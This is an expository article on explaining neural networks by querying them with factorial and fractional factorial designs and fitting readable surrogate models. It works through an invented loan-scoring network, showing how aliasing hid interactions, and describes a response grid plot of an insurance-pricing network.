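# Explaining a neural network's recommendations with designed experiments and surrogate models

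## Running an experiment on a trained network

To explain a neural network by experiment, an analyst chooses inputs according to a statistical plan, records what the network recommends for each, and fits a short, readable formula to the recommendations. This formula, called a surrogate, stands in for the network to show which inputs move the recommendation, in which direction and by how much. Such explanations matter most where networks help to make decisions about people. Feldkamp (2021), in *Data Farming Output Analysis Using Explainable AI*, names recruiting and credit as areas where "because the computer said so" is no longer enough and may lead to legal trouble.

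A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into one or more output numbers. *Metamodels for Computer-Based Engineering Design* (Simpson, Peplinski and colleagues, 1997) describes its building block, the neuron, as a linear regression with a curve applied to the result. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes η = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β, where the w's are its weights and β is a constant. It then outputs 1/(1 + e^(−η/T)), an S-shaped curve whose steepness depends on T. Networks arrange neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts all the weights step by step to reduce the error between the network's outputs and known answers.

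In a single neuron, the weights can be read almost as reasons, since a positive weight on income means that more income raises the output. This doesn't work in a network with several layers. Income enters many neurons with a different weight in each, each neuron combines it with the other inputs, and the next layer combines the results. The effect of a rise in income then depends on the values of all the other inputs, so it can't be read from any single weight. Someone who has every weight can compute the output for any input, but *Computer Experiments* (Koehler and Owen, 1996) repeats the statistician Persi Diaconis's point that being able to compute a function at any given value does not amount to understanding it.

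After training, the analyst fits a surrogate to the network's answers rather than to the real-world outcomes the network learned to predict, and leaves the network unchanged. A surrogate for a lending network therefore predicts the score the network will give an applicant, whether or not the applicant later repays. The measure of its success is fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the network's answers on a stated set of inputs. A global surrogate covers the design region, the whole range of inputs the analyst has chosen to study, while a local surrogate covers the neighbourhood of one case, such as one rejected applicant. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the local example of LIME, which fits a simple model to data close to a single prediction.

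Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that engineers usually use "surrogate" to mean a fast emulator of a slow simulation, and that the emulator may itself be opaque. A trained network is often fast enough already, so a surrogate of one must be readable to be useful.

### Factors, levels and effects

Suppose a lender's network gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and an analyst wants to know how income and existing debt affect it. The inputs she varies, income and debt, are called factors, and the values she sets them to are called levels. She sets income to 30,000 or 60,000 and debt to 5,000 or 20,000. She holds every other input fixed, so she learns nothing about the effects of those inputs. Each combination of levels she gives the network is a query (statisticians say "run"), and the score she records for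 it is the response. Two factors with two levels each make four combinations, and a design that queries all of them is called a full factorial.

| Income | Debt | Income code x₁ | Debt code x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5,000 | −1 | −1 | 48 |
| 60,000 | 5,000 | +1 | −1 | 80 |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | −1 | +1 | 40 |
| 60,000 | 20,000 | +1 | +1 | 56 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change in the response when that factor moves from low to high. Higher income adds 32 points when debt is low and 16 when debt is high, so its main effect is 24. Higher debt subtracts 8 points when income is low and 24 when income is high, so its main effect is −16. The two factors also interact, because the benefit of income depends on the level of debt. By convention, the interaction is half the difference between the two income effects, (16 − 32)/2 = −8.

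With low coded as −1 and high as +1, these results become a surrogate:

score = 56 + 12x₁ − 8x₂ − 4x₁x₂

The 56 is the average of the four scores. Each other coefficient is half its factor's effect, because moving from −1 to +1 covers two units. Kleijnen (2007), in *Regression Models and Experimental Designs*, derives this rule from least squares, the standard fitting method, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. In a two-level full factorial, each factor is high in half of the queries and low in the other half, independently of the other factors, so its least-squares coefficient is the average response at +1 minus the average at −1, divided by two.

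The size of a coefficient depends on the levels the analyst chose for that factor. Had she tried incomes of 30,000 and 35,000, she would probably have found a far smaller income effect in the same network, so a ranking of factors by coefficient partly reflects the ranges she chose. A less visible mistake is to code unordered categories as points on one scale instead of as separate yes/no variables. Kleijnen mentions a study of sonar searches for mines whose analysts coded three kinds of sea floor (clay, sand and rock) as −1, 0 and +1, which put sand halfway between the other two for no reason.

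The form of the response matters just as much. A network may output a score, a probability or only a choice, which usually comes from applying a cut-off to a score. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 50 or more. The four responses, in the order of the table, become no, yes, no, yes. Approval now follows income exactly, and debt appears to have no effect, although it lowers scores by 16 points on average. An analyst who can see the score should record it.

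### Why chosen queries can separate what records cannot

The lender could fit the surrogate to its thousands of past applications and their network scores instead of designing an experiment, but inputs in recorded data move together. Suppose that all past applicants with the high income had the low debt, and all those with the low income had the high debt. The file then contains only the scores 80 and 40, and the records don't show how much of the 40-point gap is due to income and how much to debt. Coefficients of 12 for income and −8 for debt fit the scores, but 20 and 0 fit equally well, and so do 0 and −20. Kleijnen calls such inputs collinear, and the least-squares equations for them have no unique solution. More records of the same two types would not help, but querying the network on the two missing combinations would separate the effects.

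Features in real records are usually only partly correlated, so the fit does produce an answer, but Molnar and colleagues warn that attributing effects becomes difficult when features share information. In *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018) note that people who experiment on simulations can design their inputs to suit the question, while complex machine-learning models are often restricted to observational data. That restriction largely holds for training, but it need not hold for explanation, because anyone who can send the finished network an input can also choose which input to send.

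Changing one input at a time from a single starting case, the obvious way to choose queries, does not reveal how inputs interact. For the applicant with low income and low debt, raising income alone adds 32 points and raising debt alone removes 8, so the analyst would expect a score of 72 when both are high. The network gives 56. Koehler and Owen describe the same problem in engineering, where two changes may each improve a product but together make it worse. They think the bigger problem is that good combinations go untried. Statisticians also favor factorial designs because they average out random error better than one-at-a-time changes do, but this matters little for a network whose answers contain no random error, so the reason to use factorial queries there is to detect interactions.

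Choosing the queries carries a risk, because a factorial design includes every combination of levels, even those that never occur. If the factors are age and years of work experience, the design may include a 20-year-old with 25 years in the job, and the network will return a score for this person. Molnar and colleagues object that interpretations based on such points can be misleading, because the model was never trained on them and they are unlikely to occur in use. I would not discard such queries altogether, since the score accurately describes the function at that point and an auditor worried about strange inputs may want to know it. But the score is poor evidence about how the network treats actual applicants, and averaging it into a main effect can misrepresent that treatment.

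The experiment also establishes causes only inside the network. Raising income in a query causes the score to rise, but this does not show that income causes repayment. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a forecasting model that uses wet ground to predict tomorrow's weather. Wetting the ground with a hose would change the forecast but not the weather.

### The cost of asking everything

The number of queries in a full factorial design is the product of the numbers of levels, so k two-level factors need 2ᵏ queries. Ten factors need 1,024 queries and twenty need 1,048,576, which would take about twelve days at one query a second. Using three levels instead of two raises the count for ten factors to 59,049. However, two levels can only show a straight-line effect. If the score rises with income and then flattens, the analyst needs at least three levels to detect it.

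A surrogate with a constant and ten main effects has 11 coefficients, and adding all 45 pairwise interactions brings the total to 56. A full factorial design could estimate another 968 coefficients, but these describe interactions among three or more factors, which Kleijnen calls hard to interpret and often unimportant in practice. A fractional factorial design uses a balanced subset of the full design's queries, so it cannot estimate these interactions. For ten factors, Kleijnen lists a fraction of 128 queries that still estimates every main effect and pairwise interaction separately, assuming the higher-order interactions are negligible.

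Running only a fraction of the possible queries causes aliasing, which means that some effects cannot be separated from one another. Fractional designs therefore rely on what Simpson and colleagues call the sparsity of effects principle, the assumption that main effects and low-order interactions dominate the system. They add that the principle does not always hold. There is particular reason to doubt it for neural networks, since people choose them partly because they can fit complicated relations among inputs.

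### Answers without noise

In a field trial, two plots with the same seed and the same fertiliser give different yields. A trained network, treated as a fixed function, gives the same answer to the same query every time, and repeating a query is a waste. (A language model that picks its words partly at random is an exception, unless the analyst fixes the random draws.) This changes what the errors of a surrogate mean. The usual regression model is

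response = surrogate + misfit + random error

and without random error only the misfit remains. It is systematic: wherever the surrogate is 5 points too low, it will be 5 points too low tomorrow as well. Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989), in *Designs for Computer Experiments*, noted that analysts of simulations had sometimes treated this departure as noise regardless.

The mistake matters because the ordinary significance test compares the size of an effect with random variation. When there is no random variation, the test compares the effect with the surrogate's own misfit, and Simpson and colleagues conclude that the resulting F-statistics, the usual test values in regression, have no statistical meaning. They found several published engineering studies that reported such figures as proof of an adequate model. R², the share of the variation that a surrogate reproduces, can also mislead.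 The lender's surrogate has four coefficients and was fitted to four queries, so it would match any four scores exactly and have an R² of 1. That R² doesn't show whether the surrogate is accurate for an applicant who earns 45,000.

The analyst can test the surrogate by putting new queries to the network, away from the ones she used to fit it, and reporting the average and largest errors. Simpson and colleagues call such a check essential. If new queries are impractical, she can leave out one of the old ones at a time, refit, and see how well the surrogate predicts the missing answer, provided she has more queries than coefficients. Simpson and colleagues would still keep a polynomial fitted by least squares if it agrees well with the actual values, "albeit with caution".

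A more ambitious remedy, used by Sacks, Schiller and Welch, is to model the misfit as a smooth unknown function, so that the error at one point helps predict the error nearby, and to choose the queries to suit that model. On a simulation of propane breaking down under heat, with two inputs and nine runs, their method cut the squared prediction error by a factor of 8 to 10 compared with a least-squares fit to a three-by-three factorial design. The resulting predictor matches every observed output exactly, but it cannot be summarized in a few coefficients. This makes it much less useful for explanation, so analysts of networks may sensibly accept a cruder fit, as long as they report how crude it is.

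### From field plots to networks

These designs come from agriculture. *Field experiments of factorial design* (Wishart, 1938) traces the first experiment with three factors at two levels each to Woburn in England in 1928. It tested nitrogen, potash and phosphate in all eight combinations, with four plots for each. Land and labour limited the size of such trials, and Finney (1943), in *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements*, introduced running only a fraction of the combinations. He wrote in a later article, *Recent developments in the design of field experiments*, that an experimenter who does this cannot tell which of a set of aliased effects produced an observed difference in yields. He thought fractions were of little use with fewer than five factors.

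In 1946 Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a family of designs that need even fewer runs. The number of runs is a multiple of four, and each design can test up to one fewer factor than it has runs, so 12 runs are enough for 11 factors. The designs give unbiased estimates of main effects only if interactions are negligible. In 1951 George Box and K. B. Wilson searched for the best settings of a physical process by fitting polynomials to the results of designed runs. These polynomials became known as response surfaces.

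Kleijnen puts the practical maximum for a real experiment at about ten factors and five values per factor, but neither limit applies to a computer simulation. Simulations could still be slow, so the common aim, as Sacks, Welch and colleagues described it in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (1989), was to fit a faster predictor to a set of chosen runs. Neural networks became one of these predictors, and Simpson and colleagues reviewed them in 1997 alongside polynomials as a tool for approximating engineering simulations.

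Simulations and trained networks both turn inputs into an answer by a path too complicated to follow, so it was a short step from using networks as surrogates to building surrogates of networks. Koehler and Owen cite 1995 work by Roosen, who applied the designs of computer experiments to functions fitted to data in order to see their shape. Vaughan and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo made the comparison explicit for machine learning in 2018. Even so, Palar and colleagues still describe surrogate modelling and explainable AI as having largely developed apart. Russell Barton, an engineer at Pennsylvania State University, is one of the people who have worked in both fields. His *Design of Experiments for Fitting Subsystem Metamodels* dealt with designed runs for simulations of the parts of a larger system, and he later applied the same kind of design to a network that prices insurance.

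## A worked example with eight queries

This example uses an invented lender and network, so we can compare the analyst's conclusions with the truth. The network scores loan applicants on four inputs, and the analyst sets each input to one of two levels.

| Factor | Low (−1) | High (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| A, yearly income | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| B, time in current job | 1 year | 10 years |
| C, existing debt | 5,000 | 20,000 |
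| D, age | 30 | 60 |

At these levels the network computes

score = 50 + 10A + 6B − 4C + 5AB − 5CD

The analyst doesn't know this formula and can only send in applicants and read their scores. The term 5AB means that the higher income adds 30 points for someone with ten years in the job but only 10 for a newcomer. Similarly, −5CD means that being 60 rather than 30 adds 10 points for an applicant with little debt and removes 10 for one with a lot. Age changes every applicant's score by 10 points, but its main effect is zero because the gains and losses average out.

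### Half of the sixteen combinations

A full factorial would take 16 queries, but the analyst uses 8. She writes down the eight combinations of A, B and C and sets D in each to the product of the other three codes, D = ABC. An applicant who is low on all three gets D = (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1, which is age 30. Setting D this way is a standard method of halving a four-factor experiment. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives two industrial examples, one on the stability of a chemical product and one on the failure rate of roller bearings.

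| Query | A | B | C | D = ABC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 38 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 58 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 50 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 70 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 30 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 50 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 42 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 62 |

The constant is again the average score, 400/8 = 50, and each factor's coefficient is the sum of its four high scores minus the sum of its four low ones, divided by eight:

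- A: (58 + 70 + 50 + 62) − (38 + 50 + 30 + 42) = 80, so the coefficient is 10
- B: (50 + 70 + 42 + 62) − (38 + 58 + 30 + 50) = 48, so the coefficient is 6
- C: (30 + 50 + 42 + 62) − (38 + 58 + 50 + 70) = −32, so the coefficient is −4
- D: (58 + 50 + 30 + 62) − (38 + 70 + 50 + 42) = 0, so the coefficient is 0

To look for an interaction she multiplies the codes of two factors and treats the products as a new column. The product AB is +1 in queries 1, 4, 5 and 8, whose scores add up to 200. The other four also add up to 200, so the coefficient of AB is 0. The columns for AC and BC give 0 as well. Her surrogate is

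score = 50 + 10A + 6B − 4C

The main-effects model fits all eight scores exactly, even though it has only five coefficients (a constant and four main effects), which leaves three degrees of freedom to reveal a poor fit. If she leaves out any one query, refits the model and predicts the missing score, the prediction is also exact. Her eight queries therefore give her no reason to doubt that age is irrelevant and that no factors interact, but both conclusions are false.

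### How two interactions cancelled

The cause is the rule D = ABC. It makes the product CD equal to ABC², and C² is 1 whether C is −1 or +1. CD therefore equals AB in all eight queries, and no calculation on these eight scores can tell the two interactions apart. As Rocke explains, each coefficient calculated from such a half fraction is the sum of two true ones. The analyst got zero for AB because the two true coefficients, 5 and −5, cancelled.

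The same algebra pairs all sixteen possible coefficients. AC shares its estimate with BD, and AD with BC. Each main effect shares its estimate with the interaction of the other three factors, so A is paired with BCD and D with ABC. The constant is paired with ABCD. Since this network has no interactions among three or four factors, the estimates of the constant and the main effects were correct.

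An exact cancellation is contrived, but aliasing can mislead the analyst without one. If the coefficient of CD had been −3, she would have found an interaction of 2 and might have dismissed it as small. If the coefficient had been +5, she would have found a single interaction of 10 and probably credited all of it to income and time in the job.

A main effect of zero for age doesn't establish that age is inert, because an inert factor has no effect in any combination. Rocke points out that if any one of the four factors is inert, the eight queries form a full factorial in the other three. An analyst who took age to be inert because of that zero would therefore believe that she had a complete experiment on income, job and debt, and that the absence of an AB interaction was a firm result.

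Rocke describes the same problem at a new chemical plant, where a filtration cycle took about twice the 40 minutes usual at older plants. The investigators varied seven possible causes in eight runs. Temperature had the second-largest coefficient, −8.3, but its column also contained the interaction between water supply and caustic soda. They then ran eight more combinations with every sign reversed. Temperature's coefficient shrank to −0.2, while the column containing the interaction came out at −8.1. If they had stopped after the first eight runs, they might have adjusted the temperature with little effect on the filtration time.

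### Querying the other half

The lender's analyst can similarly set D = −ABC, which gives the eight combinations she has not yet tried, and compare the new scores with her surrogate's predictions.

| Query | A | B | C | D = −ABC | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 48 | 38 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 48 | 58 |
| 11 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 40 | 50 |
| 12 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 80 | 70 |
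| 13 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 40 | 30 |
| 14 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 40 | 50 |
| 15 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 32 | 42 |
| 16 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 72 | 62 |

The surrogate is wrong by 10 points on each of these queries. Any one of them would have revealed the problem, which leaving out old queries could not do, but a single query would not have shown which interaction was missing.

In this half CD equals −AB, so the AB column estimates AB minus CD. The scores give (48 + 80 + 40 + 72) − (48 + 40 + 40 + 32) = 80, and dividing by eight gives a coefficient of 10. The analyst now has two equations, AB + CD = 0 from the first half and AB − CD = 10 from the second. Half their sum gives AB = 5, and subtracting this from the first equation leaves CD = −5. The remaining coefficients are the same in both halves, and she has recovered the network's full formula.

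Starting with the second half would have been no safer. Those eight scores fit 50 + 10A + 6B − 4C + 10AB exactly, which again leaves age out, and they fit equally well with −10CD in place of 10AB. Analysts often settle such a choice by a rule of thumb called effect heredity. The documentation for the statistics package JMP (2026) defines its strong form, under which a model may include an interaction only if it also includes all of the interaction's lower-order components. Income and time in the job have large main effects and age has none, so the rule favours AB. She would then have estimated the AB interaction at twice its true size and missed the CD interaction entirely. There is no reason to expect a network to follow the rule, and this one doesn't, because age has no main effect but does interact with C.

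Four extra queries would also have been enough. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends repeating the four queries that had A low, this time with A high, which brings the total to 12. The analyst then has every combination of B, C and D for applicants with the higher income. Among those eight, the scores where CD is +1 add up to 220 and those where it is −1 add up to 260, so the coefficient of CD is −40/8 = −5. Since the first half showed that AB and CD sum to zero, AB must be 5. This shortcut works only if the interaction between debt and age is the same at both incomes.

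### The general expansion and the variance

The loan formula has a form that fits any network at two levels per factor. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove that every function f of n inputs coded −1 and +1 can be written in exactly one way as

f(x) = Σ c_S × (product of the inputs in S)

where S runs over all 2ⁿ subsets of the inputs. The empty subset gives the constant, single inputs give the main-effect terms, and larger subsets give the interactions. Four factors have 16 coefficients, of which the loan network uses six. The theorem assumes nothing about how complicated the network is. It does apply only at the chosen levels, so it leaves open how the score curves between them.

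Each coefficient c_S is the average, over all 2ⁿ combinations, of the response multiplied by the product of the inputs in S. This is the adding and subtracting the analyst did. It works because the product of two different columns has as many +1s as −1s, so all the other terms average to zero. In a fraction of the combinations, some of these products no longer balance. The product of the AB and CD columns is ABCD, which is +1 in all eight of the analyst's first queries, so her estimate of AB also included CD.

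The same balance gives a simple rule for the variance, which is the average squared distance of the responses from their mean: it equals the sum of the squares of all the coefficients except the constant. For the loan network,

variance = 10² + 6² + (−4)² + 5² + (−5)² = 202

Income accounts for 100 of this, or about half. Time in the job accounts for 36, debt for 16, and the two interactions for 25 each. The first surrogate keeps only the three main effects, so it explains 152/202, or about 75%, of the variance over all 16 combinations, compared with 100% over the eight it was fitted to. The remaining 50 is its mean squared error, since it has no error on those eight combinations and an error of 10 on each of the other eight.

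This calculation gives each of the 16 kinds of applicant equal weight. If hardly any 60-year-olds with large debts apply, the interaction between debt and age will account for a different share of the variation in real scores, even though its coefficient is unchanged.

### When the score becomes a decision

Now suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 55 or more. It would approve five of the 16 combinations using the network's scores and six using the surrogate's. The decisions differ for only one combination, so the surrogate matches 94% of the network's decisions, although it explains only 75% of the variance in the scores. Most of its 10-point errors don't move an applicant's score across the cut-off.

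The exception is a 30-year-old with the higher income, little debt and one year in the job. The surrogate predicts a score of 58 and approval, but the network gives 48 and the lender refuses the loan. An otherwise identical 60-year-old scores 58 and gets the loan. Of the eight pairs of applicants who differ only in age, this is the only one in which age changes the decision. The surrogate is therefore wrong about the applicant with the best grounds for complaining about age, and a lender would be wrong to cite the 94% as evidence that age plays no part.

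The network approves applicants who have the higher income and either ten years in the job or both little debt and an age of 60. The surrogate uses the same rule without the age condition.

The rate of agreement also depends on the lender's cut-off. At 60 points, the same surrogate agrees with the network on all 16 combinations, and at 45 it agrees on 13. The rate should also be compared with what trivial rules achieve. At the original cut-off of 55, refusing everyone would match 11 of the network's 16 decisions, and approving only applicants with both the higher income and ten years in the job would match 15, as many as the surrogate does.

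A cut-off can also create interactions that the score does not have. O'Donnell and Tan give the example of a majority vote among three inputs, which is +1 if at least two of them are +1. It depends only on whether the plain sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is positive, yet its expansion is

majority = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

By the rule for variance, the three-way interaction accounts for a quarter of the variation in the outcome. A network with additive scores can therefore produce decisions that involve interactions. In the loan example, describing the scores takes 6 of the 16 possible coefficients, but describing the decisions takes all 16 if approval is coded as +1 and refusal as −1.

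This causes trouble for an analyst who can see only decisions. In the first eight queries, the lender approves two of the four older applicants and one of the four younger ones, which suggests that being older adds 25 percentage points to the chance of approval. Over all 16 combinations, it approves three of eight older applicants and two of eight younger ones, a difference of 12.5 points, so the first estimate is twice the true effect. The excess comes from the interaction among A, B and C, which the cut-off created and which the eight queries cannot separate from the effect of D, so the analyst would have noticed age only by luck.

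O'Donnell and Tan define a measure better suited to yes/no responses. The influence of an input is the fraction of combinations in which changing that input alone reverses the outcome. In the loan decisions, income has an influence of 5/8 and time in the job 3/8. Debt and age each have an influence of 1/8, even though their main effects on the score are −8 and 0. An analyst who has the scores should fit the surrogate to them and apply the cut-off afterwards. She should then list the applicants for whom the surrogate's decision differs from the network's, because the percentage of agreement doesn't identify them.

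### Resolution

The NIST statistics handbook page *Confounding (also called aliasing)* sets out the algebra of aliasing. Multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D gives I = ABCD, where I is a column of +1s. Multiplying I = ABCD by any effect then gives the effect it is aliased with. For example, multiplying by AB gives AB = CD. Statisticians grade how serious a fraction's aliasing is by its resolution, which is the number of letters in the shortest product that equals I, written as a Roman numeral. The lender's eight queries have resolution IV because ABCD has four letters.

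| Resolution | A main effect may share its estimate with | A two-factor interaction may share its estimate with |
|---|---|---|
| III | two-factor interactions | main effects |
| IV | three-factor interactions | other two-factor interactions |
| V | four-factor interactions | three-factor interactions |

The table gives the worst case in each row. The resolution IV design gave the analyst correct estimates of all four main effects, which a resolution III design would not have done. If she had set D = BC, the estimate for time in the job (B) would have included the coefficient of CD and come out at 1 instead of 6. If she had set D = AB, the estimate for age (D) would have included the coefficient of AB, and she would have reported that older applicants score 10 points more on average.

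Resolution V separates all the main effects and two-factor interactions from one another, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. With five factors, this takes 16 queries, with the fifth factor set to E = ABCD. Rocke tests such a fraction on data from a chemical reactor experiment that ran all 32 combinations. Five coefficients stand out in the full data, namely those of catalyst, temperature, concentration, the temperature-catalyst interaction and the temperature-concentration interaction. The same five stand out in the half fraction, and Rocke asks what the experimenters gained from the other 16 runs.

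Aliasing accounts exactly for the differences between the two sets of estimates. The interaction between catalyst and temperature is 6.625 in the full data and 5.375 in the half fraction. The half-fraction estimate is the sum of that interaction and the one among feed rate, agitation rate and concentration, which is −1.25 in the full data. The half fraction worked because all the interactions among three or more factors were small, and the −1.25 interaction was the largest of them in magnitude.

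### When a network meets the assumptions

Fractions depend on two separate assumptions, that only a few effects are large and that interactions among many factors are weak. The loan network fully satisfies the second because it has no interactions among three or four factors. It also has only five of the 15 possible non-constant terms, but two of them happened to share a column. Having few effects makes such a collision less likely but doesn't rule it out.

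Rocke gives a mathematical reason to expect weak high-order interactions. A main effect approximates a slope of the response, and an interaction approximates a change in slope. If the function is smooth and the levels are close together, a straight line approximates it well. A slightly larger region needs a quadratic, and each further order usually adds less. The analyst can therefore usually weaken high-order interactions by moving the levels closer together. This also makes the other effects smaller, but a network has no random error to hide them. The drawback is that the surrogate then describes only a small range of applicants. An income range from 30,000 to 60,000 is wide, and a network may contain sharp thresholds within it, so Rocke's argument may not apply there.

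Studies of networks also provide direct evidence, mostly for inputs coded −1 and +1. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that ordinary training favours low-order formulas. In its experiments, networks trained without some of the possible inputs tended to fill the gap with lower-order terms, though the paper proves this only for simple linear models. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) treats the tendency as established for many classes of network. This tendency is encouraging for designed experiments, which often include combinations absent from the training data.

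The support for the other assumption is weaker. *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) interprets the earlier findings as a bias towards formulas that are low-order but dense, meaning that many low-order coefficients are nonzero. Such a network might have few three-factor interactions but many two-factor ones. Many of these two-factor interactions would share columns in a resolution IV design, so an analyst who suspects a dense network should use resolution V, even though it needs more runs. Drawing the fraction at random is another option, but it introduces its own errors.

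A tendency in training doesn't guarantee how a finished network behaves either. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) cites a proof by Gorji and colleagues that networks tend towards low-order coefficients, but it also cites work by Barak and colleagues showing that networks can learn sparse parities. A parity is a pure high-order interaction whose value is the product of several inputs, so changing any one of them reverses it. If the data contain such a pattern and training lasts long enough, the network may learn it. Suppose that a five-factor network computes only the product ABCD. The 16-query design with E = ABCD has resolution V, and its estimates would show a single large main effect for E, a factor that the network ignores. The surrogate would fit all 16 answers but wrongly predict that changing E alone would change the network's answer.

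## A full grid of queries on an insurance pricing network

A full factorial has no aliasing because it includes every combination of levels. It requires many queries, but a small network can process thousands of them in a few seconds, so with half a dozen inputs an analyst can run the whole grid. She then has to make sense of all the outputs. Russell Barton, who earlier worked on designed experiments for simulations, suggests plotting every output instead of fitting a surrogate. He published the method, called a response grid plot, in the IMA Journal of Management Mathematics in 2025. In a 2026 conference talk, *Response Grid Plots for Model-Agnostic Explainable AI*, he applied it to a network that predicts health insurance premiums.

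Barton argues that effects and interactions describe a response adequately if it is well behaved, but not if it has local anomalies. For example, suppose a four-input network returns 160 for one of the 16 combinations and 0 for the other 15. In the general expansion for two-level inputs, each coefficient is the average of the 16 responses, each multiplied by +1 or −1, so every coefficient is either 10 or −10. A surrogate with the constant, the main effects and the pairwise interactions keeps 11 of the 16 coefficients. It explains two-thirds of the variance and predicts 110 where the network returns 160. Because the coefficients are all the same size, nobody reading the formula would guess that the network responds to a single combination, although this would be obvious in a drawing of the 16 responses.

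### Cubes inside cubes

A response grid plot starts with a small cube for three factors. The first factor increases from left to right, the second from front to back and the third from bottom to top. Copies of this cube form a larger cube, with the next three factors increasing in the same directions, and copies of the larger cube can be arranged in the same way for another three. The position of a point gives the levels of up to nine factors. Barton draws a disk at each point whose area represents the response. He considers nine factors impractical if more than two of them have more than two levels, though eight may still work.

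In the lender example, income, time in the job and debt would form a cube with eight disks, and there would be two such cubes side by side, one for each age. For an applicant with the lower income, one year in the job and little debt, the disk would grow from 38 in the younger cube to 48 in the older one. If the same applicant had a large debt, it would shrink from 40 to 30. Anyone comparing the cubes would see that age matters and that the direction of its effect depends on debt, which the analyst missed with her first eight queries.

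Each disk shows the network's actual answer, and the plot has no coefficients, so there is no misfit. Such a plot is complete only at the chosen levels, though Barton calls one of his a "complete explanation" of a model. It doesn't show what happens between two disks, and the reader has to do the summarizing that a surrogate would do. Moderate differences are also easy to overlook, because doubling the response doubles a disk's area but makes it only 1.4 times as wide. A disk's area can't show a negative answer, so the analyst should check the smallest and largest answers as numbers too.

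### The insurance grid

The data come from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, and contain the premiums of 986 policyholders, with ten inputs for each. (A later section describes an experiment on a different file, Medical Insurance Cost.) Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, had already trained a network on these records. It has one layer of ten neurons and one output neuron, with 121 weights and constants in total. They trained it on three-quarters of the records and tested it on the rest. Its R² against the recorded premiums was 0.93 on the training records and 0.80 on the test records, so its predictions are less accurate outside the training set, even for real customers.

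Barton's slides cite this work but don't make clear whether he queried the same network or trained his own on the same file. If he trained his own, that could explain some of the differences between the two sets of findings.

He set the range of each input on the grid to its range in the data.

| Input | Number of levels | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 5 | 18, 30, 42, 54, 66 |
| Height | 4 | across the range in the data |
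| Weight | 4 | across the range in the data |
| Major surgeries | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Blood pressure problems | 2 | no, yes |
| Transplants | 2 | no, yes |

These levels make 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,280 queries. Each query also needs values for the other four inputs (diabetes, chronic disease, known allergies and a family history of cancer), but the slides don't give the values Barton used. The plot describes only people who share those values. Borgonovo and colleagues found that chronic disease and a family history of cancer both raise premiums for policyholders between 25 and 49, so the plot could look different for people with and without a chronic disease. Including both levels of all four inputs would take 20,480 queries. The network could easily handle that many, but the plot has room for only nine of the ten factors.

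### What the disks showed

The plot of all 1,280 answers was too crowded to read. Height seemed to have little or no effect, so Barton redrew the plot with only two heights, which halved the number of disks. Height ran from bottom to top in each small cube, and the top and bottom disks were about the same size. He then averaged the answers over height and drew the resulting 320 disks.

Barton did these steps in the right order. He compared the disks within each cube, at fixed values of the other plotted inputs. A small average effect would not have justified dropping height, as the worked example showed with age. Height could still matter for people with different values of the four inputs he did not vary.

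Age had the strongest effect, with a sudden jump in the predicted premium from age 30 upwards. The grid has no ages between 18 and 30, so it can't show where in those twelve years the jump occurs, or whether the premium climbs steadily instead. Other evidence points to a change near 30. When Borgonovo and colleagues compared each policyholder with an average one, age strongly lowered the premium for those under 30 and raised it for those over 50. A few dozen more queries at ages between 18 and 30 would show how the premium rises in the network that Barton studied. Weight had a smaller, gradual effect, with heavier people charged more.

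Barton marked two other patterns as strange. Premiums generally fell as the number of surgeries rose, except for young people of high weight. At age 18, a transplant lowered the premium, again except at high weight. A surrogate with only main effects could not have reproduced either exception, because it would give surgeries and transplants each the same direction of effect for everyone.

### Premiums below zero

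Some of the predicted premiums were negative. These were for young people with a transplant and several surgeries, and the data contain almost nobody like that. Fewer than 10% of the policyholders are between 18 and 21, only one 18-year-old has had a transplant, and the youngest person with more than one surgery is 49.

The last of these facts affects much more of the grid than the negative premiums do. Three of the five ages (18, 30 and 42) are below 49, and two of the four surgery levels are above one. As a result, 384 queries, or 30% of the grid, describe people under 49 with two or three surgeries, and the records contain no such people. Much of the apparent fall in premiums with surgeries comes from these queries. At 18, 30 and 42, the data can support only the step from no surgeries to one. At 54 and 66 they can also support the later steps, so an analyst studying how the network treats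 surgical patients should look at those ages first.

How much the negative premiums matter depends on how the insurer uses the network. If the network prices every application automatically, they are a serious fault, because an 18-year-old with a transplant and two operations may well apply one day. The insurer would need a minimum price, or a rule that sends unusual applications to a person. If the insurer wants to know how the network prices existing customers, Molnar and colleagues' objection to unrealistic queries applies, and the negative premiums don't belong in the average effect of surgeries or transplants. The positive premiums in the same part of the grid look reasonable but have no better support.

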